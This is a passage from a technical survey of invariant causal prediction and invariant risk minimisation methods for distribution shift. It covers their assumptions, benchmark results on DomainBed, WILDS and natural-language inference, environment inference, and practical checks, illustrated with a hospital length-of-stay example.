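The reweighting penalty provided most of the improvement when there were few real interventions, but adding more hardly improved its results. DRIG improved steadily up to seven environments and overtook the reweighting penalty at five. Both comparisons somewhat favour the new methods, because the researchers chose each method's settings by its error on the test environments and selected the 50 test environments in which a regression trained on untouched cells did worst. One of the ten training interventions also targets EIF1 itself, which breaks modularity. The experiment measures only prediction, because nobody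 knows which of the nine genes affect EIF1.

### Choosing what to change

Interventions cost money, so an experimenter wants to run the most informative ones first. For instance, if only the billing noise has changed so far, another experiment on billing would not help ICP, but one that changed the spread of severity would identify severity as a cause. *Active Invariant Causal Prediction* (Gamella and Heinze-Deml, 2020) uses this kind of reasoning to give rules for selecting the next experiment. The rules are designed to find the direct causes with few interventions while keeping ICP's limit on false claims.

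A single well-chosen intervention can be enough to identify all the parents. Peters and colleagues show this for linear Gaussian models by intervening on a "youngest" parent, meaning one that does not affect any other parent. If every other parent affects it directly, this intervention identifies them all, except when the coefficients take coincidental values. The experimenter does not know in advance which variable is the youngest parent, so rules for choosing interventions step by step are useful.

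When environments are made by editing data, software can choose them during training. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) starts from a transformation with an adjustable setting, such as the share of images with a misleading colour. The method learns a probability distribution over that setting and draws environments from it. Training alternates between updating the distribution and updating the predictor. The method can be combined with any of the usual penalties, including those of IRM and V-REx.

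The adaptive version of IRM raised test accuracy on Colored MNIST from 66.8% to 72.3%. Ordinary IRM reached 72.2% when the researchers hand-picked training environments with 20% and 80% misleading colours, so the gain comes from a wider range of environments, whether chosen by hand or by adaptation. On digits rotated by five angles, accuracy at the worst angle rose from 65.8% to 94.2%. But the adaptive version trained on all five angles and ordinary IRM on only two, so much of that gain probably comes from having seen the test angles.

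It is also unclear how much the learned distribution contributes. The published objective chooses both the predictor and the environments to minimise the loss, which by itself favours environments where the shortcut works. A separate term keeps the distribution close to its starting point. When Matymov and colleagues removed that term, the average share of misleading colours fell from 35% to 20%, and accuracy fell to 67.5%. So the variety of environments seems to come largely from the starting distribution. The researchers also acknowledge that someone still has to specify the transformation. Anyone who writes a program to recolour digits must already suspect that colour is the spurious feature.

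## Environments that arise on their own

A *naturally arising environment* is a site, period, batch or data source that nobody set up for the analysis. Nobody chose how it would differ from the others, and it usually differs in several ways at once. A partner hospital may have sicker patients, an earlier discharge policy and a less careful billing contractor. Each of these differences can violate an assumption that some method needs.

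| What differs | Hospital example | Methods it harms |
|---|---|---|
| The distribution of the causes | B has sicker patients | NSR, which flags severity. Also V-REx, if stays vary more among severe cases |
| The noise in Y | Stays are less predictable at B | ICP, which returns nothing, and V-REx, which can prefer billed days |
| The equation for Y | B discharges patients earlier | ICP, V-REx and IRM |
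| Almost everything, so that the environments barely overlap | A treats mild cases and B severe ones | ICP and IRM |
| Only things unrelated to the spurious feature | The mix of blood types | All of them, since the data contain no evidence against billed days |

Sicker patients at B help ICP, which needs the causes to shift. The other differences help none of the methods.

### Several assumptions failing at once

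V-REx and IRMv1 can behave oddly when the equation for Y differs between hospitals. Suppose each unit of severity adds one day to the stay at A but half a day at B, and all the noise variances are 1. ERM gives severity a weight of 0.36 and billed days a weight of 0.52, and its risk happens to be 0.52 at both hospitals. The V-REx penalty is therefore zero, so V-REx gives the same predictor as ERM. IRMv1 with a very large λ has risks of 1.97 at A and 1.21 at B, barely better than the 2 and 1.25 of a predictor that uses no features.

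No set of features is invariant here, so ICP should return nothing. But the linear residual test would return severity, which is correct only by luck. The pooled slope of 0.75 is too low at A and too high at B by the same amount, so the residual variances are equal.

IRM tolerates unequal noise only when Y is a quantity, such as a number of days. With a yes-or-no outcome, noise changes the best prediction. Suppose severe cases always return after discharge, but clerks record the outcome wrongly for 10% of patients at A and 30% at B. The recorded return rate among severe cases is then 90% at A and 70% at B, so even the causal predictor violates the IRM constraint. This matters because most real benchmarks for these methods have categorical outcomes.

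Poor overlap makes violations hard to detect. IRM compares the average of Y only at values that occur in more than one environment, so if A treats only mild cases and B only severe ones, it has nothing to compare. *When Shift Happens* demonstrates this problem in a simulation where a hidden variable affects both X and Y, and its average differs greatly between environments. Y rises with X inside every environment but falls with X in the pooled data. Ordinary regression learned the wrong sign, and IRM, V-REx and group DRO behaved similarly. Giving the regression summary statistics for each environment, such as the mean of X, restored the right sign.

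### Shortcuts in natural-language inference

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, tested IRMv1 on one task, natural-language inference, with increasingly realistic shortcuts. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first implies the second.

In the simplest experiment, each sentence was a single letter, and the premise implied the hypothesis if the letters matched. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels and added another letter that agreed with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the next experiment, they used BERT, a pretrained language model, on real sentence pairs and put an artificial token in front of each hypothesis. The token matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.

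The last two experiments used shortcuts that were already in the data. People who write contradictions for such datasets often use words like "not", so a model can guess many answers from the hypothesis alone. Pairs whose two sentences share many words also tend to be implications. The table gives results on cases where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer, with standard deviations across random seeds. The last row is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and the other rows are accuracies.

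| Text | Shortcut | ERM | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Added letter | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Real | Added token | 79.2 ± 1.5 | 83.5 ± 0.7 |
| Real | Clues in the hypothesis | 62.6 ± 1.2 | 65.1 ± 2.3 |
| Real | Shared words | 62.7 ± 2.0 | 64.1 ± 3.9 |

IRMv1's advantage shrinks from 100 points to less than two, and in the last row it is smaller than the variation between IRMv1's runs. With the added token, a model trained without any shortcut scored 88.9%, so IRMv1 recovered a little under half of what ERM lost. The real text predicted the label better than the token did (about 90% against 80%), so ERM could gain little by relying on the token.

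IRMv1 also lost accuracy elsewhere. With clues in the hypothesis, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 91.4% where the clue was right and from 84.5% to 82.6% where there was no clue. On two outside test sets that target similar shortcuts, IRMv1 did no better than ERM on one and worse on the other.

The last two experiments used natural shortcuts but artificial environments. Dranker and colleagues trained a model that saw only the shortcut, used this model to sort the cases into those where the shortcut was right, wrong or uninformative, and then sampled from these groups. Among the cases with a shortcut, the shortcut was right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. One dataset covers several genres of text, which would have made natural environments, but the main experiments did not use them that way. The study therefore gives an optimistic estimate of how well IRMv1 works with real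 environments, where nobody arranges for the shortcut to vary.

Even this arrangement probably broke an assumption of IRM, which requires categorical labels to be equally noisy in every environment. For clues in the hypothesis, human annotators agreed with each other much less often on cases where the shortcut was wrong. One environment had three times the share of these cases that the other had, so its labels were probably noisier.

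Dranker and colleagues also varied the share of cases with a shortcut, the strength of the shortcut and the amount of data. IRMv1 tended to beat ERM only when all three were high. In smaller samples, some runs produced a model that did about as well as guessing, even on the training data. An analyst can spot such runs without data from a new environment, but nobody knows how to set λ to prevent them.

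### DomainBed and WILDS

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) began comparisons on a wider range of data. Its benchmark, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into environments such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. In each test, a network is trained on all but one environment and evaluated on the one left out. The first release compared ERM with eight other methods, including IRM. The researchers tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks.

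They compared three rules for choosing among the settings. The table gives average accuracy over all seven datasets and on Colored MNIST alone.

| Data used to choose settings | ERM, all | IRM, all | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused cases from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training environment in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
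| Cases from the test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ERM by more than one point on average under any rule. IRM led overall only under the last rule, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider a valid way to run a benchmark. Its lead came entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0% under that rule and ERM averaged 70.7%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point to a likely reason. In every dataset except Colored MNIST, moving to a new environment changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to their labels. For example, a photograph and a sketch of a dog have the same label. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes another benchmark's distinction between *diversity shift*, in which new environments contain unfamiliar inputs, and *correlation shift*, in which a spurious correlation weakens or reverses. IRM addresses correlation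 shift but may do nothing about diversity shift, which is a broader form of covariate shift.

The first release of DomainBed did not include V-REx. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports later DomainBed results for each Colored MNIST test environment. In the environment where the correlation between colour and label is reversed, ERM scored 21.1%, IRM 21.5% and V-REx 20.3%. Neither penalty stopped the model from relying on colour when the settings were chosen in an ordinary way.

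The other large benchmark from this period, WILDS, consists of ten real datasets, including satellite images and tissue samples. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that methods that excel on synthetic tasks still lose a lot of accuracy under the natural shifts in WILDS. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that, in early tests, IRM did not improve on ERM for any of the datasets.

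In 2025 Yoshida and Slavakis still described well-tuned ERM as hard for IRM's variants to beat. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why ERM so often wins on realistic data. The available environments usually do not determine which features are invariant, and even when they do, those features may predict poorly where the model is meant to be used.

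### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shifts

Researchers have recently questioned whether these benchmarks test invariance methods at all. In many of them, models that are more accurate on the training environments are also more accurate on the new one, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. If models gained accuracy from shortcuts that reversed in the new environment, the models that did better in training should do worse there.

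*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2026) derives conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets it audits still show accuracy on the line, so they are poor tests of robustness to spurious correlations. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* similarly concludes that a benchmark is informative about causal methods when the non-causal correlations reverse, or become weak enough, in the new environment.

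Averages can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of cases where the usual pattern breaks down. They found groups, sometimes more than half of the test set, in which higher training accuracy went with lower test accuracy. Such a search will find some of these cases by chance. Stronger evidence is that the cases in each group are similar in meaning, which random errors would not be.

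This counters the claim that DomainBed refuted the methods, but it does not show that they work. It also does not show how common harmful reversals are outside benchmarks, because their frequency cannot be measured from datasets selected for having them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests that these methods suit simple spurious signals that shift strongly, such as colour, but not the subtle, complex shifts in DomainBed. Even in the favourable case, its results on a version of Colored MNIST show only a modest advantage. IRM led ERM by 72% to 69% with 500 training images and by 91% to 90% with 2,000.

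A better test would use natural events that change one part of a system abruptly. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* gives a pandemic as an example. A hospital's switch to a new record system might be another, because it changes how staff keep records but not what makes patients ill.

### Causal features in new places

DomainBed and WILDS compare training methods. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) instead tested whether a model restricted to the causes of Y predicts better in a new environment than a model that uses all the features. Their 16 prediction tasks came from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and had natural environments such as different groups of people.

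For each task, they used published research to sort the features. "Causal" features almost certainly affect the outcome and are unlikely to be its effects. The "arguably causal" set adds features that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. For diabetes, education counts as causal, obesity as arguably causal and high blood pressure as an effect. They then trained about 42,000 models, using standard methods as well as IRM and V-REx.

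In all 16 tasks, the models with all features were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the original environments and the new one. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and models with only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome. Their accuracy was also no more stable than that of the full models. It fell by significantly more in seven tasks and by less in only one, where the causal model just predicted the most common outcome. Adding known effects of Y to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks that had such effects.

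IRM and V-REx need at least two large training environments, and eight tasks had them. Neither method improved on a standard model with the arguably causal features in any of these tasks. However, Nastl and Hardt chose settings by accuracy in the training environments, which gives little reason to pick a strong penalty.

The causal sets were sometimes tiny. For deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt classed five of the 7,491 features as causal. A set that omits most of the parents of Y isn't guaranteed to be invariant, so the comparison doesn't show how the complete set of parents would do. The arguably causal set had 1,445 features and is probably a fairer test, but it may include effects of Y. Nastl and Hardt also checked 500 random subsets of features per task, and almost none beat using all the features. The exception was a task about whether students answer a question correctly, where dropping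 the skill being tested helped, although that skill is clearly a cause.

They say their findings do not contradict the theory but suggest that its assumptions rarely hold in such data. One reason is that causal effects vary from place to place. For instance, smaller classes may have improved results in Tennessee but much less in California.

*When Shift Happens* gives a more specific explanation: hidden variables affect both the features and Y, and their distribution differs between environments. A feature that doesn't cause Y can then improve predictions by standing in for the hidden variable. For example, if patients' ages weren't recorded, their type of insurance would still reveal something about age, so a model that used it would adapt better to a hospital with older patients. The paper also proves that predicting well under such shifts requires learning relationships specific to each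 environment, which invariance methods try to remove, and it reports signs of hidden confounding in real tabular benchmarks. This confounding explains the results of Nastl and Hardt but doesn't vindicate the invariance methods, because it makes modularity fail for the measured features.

Kostin and colleagues identify a situation in which causal knowledge does help. Suppose the analyst has a few labelled cases from the new hospital and two models from the old ones, one that uses severity alone and one that also uses billed days. If the models' risks at the new hospital differ by Δ, the analyst needs a number of labelled cases proportional to 1/Δ to choose reliably between them. A difference of 0.01 takes 50 times as many cases as a difference of 0.5. They prove that no procedure can do fundamentally better, even with unlimited data from the old hospitals. In linear models, large shifts produce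 large differences in risk, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new hospital is very different from the old ones.

### Poor prediction and correct causes

None of this shows that a method identifies the wrong causes. In the original hospital example, a method that correctly returned severity alone would still perform worse than ERM at both A and B.

Refuting a method for identifying causes requires showing that it identifies false ones, ideally by experiment, as in the yeast study of Peters and colleagues. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* at least scores the two aims separately on six real tabular datasets. With ten selected features, its invariance method found more causal features than the same learner without invariance on four datasets and the same number on one. The invariance method beat random selection on four datasets, while the ordinary learner did so on two.

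However, the evidence on identifying causes in natural environments is not encouraging. Nastl and Hardt ran ICP on six tasks, and it returned any causes in only one. The five empty results are consistent with ICP's guarantee, which only limits false causes, but they are of little use to someone who wants to know what affects diabetes.

A fall in accuracy is also weak evidence that the equation for Y has changed. If a new hospital has more patients whose chance of readmission is close to 50%, even a perfect causal model will make more mistakes there. A more direct test compares outcomes across hospitals for patients with the same values of the suspected causes.

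### When nobody has labelled the environments

Many datasets come as a single table with no environment labels. In 2021 Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel proposed environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which infers the labels. It starts with an ordinary trained model and divides the cases into two groups to maximise that model's IRMv1 penalty. It then trains an invariant predictor on the two groups.

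On Colored MNIST, ERM relies on colour, so this step tends to separate the images whose colour matches the label from the rest. The correlation between colour and label then differs sharply between the groups, so the invariant predictor stops using colour. But the procedure discourages the use of whichever feature the first model relies on. If shape were the stronger signal, the groups would differ in how well shape matches the label, and the second step would discard shape.

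No method can avoid this problem in general. The hospital example shows why. At hospital A, severity affects the stay and the stay affects the bill, with all noise variances equal to 1. Now reverse every arrow:

- X2 = noise with variance 3
- Y = 2/3·X2 + noise with variance 2/3
- X1 = 1/2·Y + noise with variance 1/2

With Gaussian noise, this model produces the same joint distribution of X1, Y and X2, but the cause is now X2. Any procedure that uses only the data must divide the cases in the same way and select the same cause under both models, so it is wrong under one of them. An analyst therefore cannot infer environments from the data alone whenever two models with different causes fit the data equally well. Non-Gaussian noise can sometimes rule out one of the models, which is how LiNGAM works.

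Lin, Zhu and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2022 and proposed ZIN, which forms environments from additional variables such as time or location. The distribution of Y given its causes must not depend on these variables, and the relationship between Y and each spurious feature must change with them. These conditions are close to modularity and descendant activation, so an analyst needs much the same knowledge as someone with labelled environments.

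Another approach is to cluster cases by their features. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, divide the features into stable and environment-specific ones, cluster the cases on the environment-specific features and merge any cluster that is too small. They then penalise the variance of the risk across clusters, as V-REx does. Their aim is prediction, and they assume that the distribution of Y given all the features never changes.

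Clustering on features can badly mislead an analyst who is trying to identify causes. Suppose the analyst puts patients with short bills in one environment and patients with long bills in the other. Once the bill is known, the environment adds no information, so {billed days} and {severity, billed days} both pass ICP's test. {severity} fails because, among equally ill patients, those with long bills stayed longer. The empty set fails too. ICP therefore returns billed days, the feature used to form the clusters, as the cause. If the analyst had clustered on severity instead, ICP would have returned severity.

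### Checks before choosing a method

An analyst can look for many of these problems before fitting a model, starting with where the environment labels come from. A site or an admission date is fixed before the stay begins, whereas a label computed from the stay or the bill can create the error just described.

The next step is to train one classifier to predict the environment from the features and another to predict it from the features and Y. If the features alone identify the environment almost perfectly, the environments overlap too little. The analyst can restrict the comparison to cases that could plausibly have come from more than one environment, but the conclusions then apply only to those cases. If adding Y does not improve the prediction, the distribution of Y given all the features is probably the same in every environment, and there is little for IRM to correct. *When Shift Happens*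 measures the same quantities with mutual information.

The remaining checks require a provisional list of causes.

| Check | How to run it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of the suspected causes | Compare their distributions across environments | If they shift, ICP has something to work with but NSR will flag them. If they are stable, NSR's main assumption holds but ICP may return nothing |
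| Stability of the equation for Y | Regress Y on the suspected causes in each environment and compare the coefficients | If they differ, the equation has changed or the list is wrong, and none of the methods is safe |
| Equality of noise | Compare the residual variances of those regressions | If they differ, ICP and V-REx are unsuitable, but IRM and EILLS can still work for a numerical outcome |
| Number of environments | Count them, and estimate how many independent spurious signals there might be | NSR needs at least three, and IRM may need more environments than spurious signals. ICP, V-REx and EILLS can manage with two if those differ in the right ways |

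For a yes-or-no outcome, the analyst should compare outcome rates instead of residual variances. If 30% of patients with a given severity return at one hospital and 40% at the other, the causal predictor fails IRM's requirement as well. A temperature shift like the one in the bike-rental data would have shown up in the first row of the table and been evidence against NSR.

The number of environments also limits how well an analyst can tune a penalty. Choosing λ by holding out one environment at a time requires at least three, because the penalty compares training environments and holding out one of two leaves only one. Even with three, this method can produce a poor λ if the held-out environments don't resemble the new one, as the second row of the DomainBed results shows.

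The cause of a failed check is not always clear. If the coefficients differ between hospitals, the discharge policy may have changed, or the feature list may include billed days or omit age. Trying several plausible lists helps, but a list chosen because it passes may have passed partly because several were tried.

Finally, the analyst can plant a known shortcut by adding an artificial column that follows length of stay closely at one hospital and loosely at another, and then check whether the method rejects it. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* does this on a larger scale by adding synthetic shifts and sampling bias to real clinical data. A method that keeps the planted column is unlikely to find a subtler shortcut in the same data. Rejecting the column is only a minimum requirement, because the analyst chose how it shifts, unlike a real shortcut.
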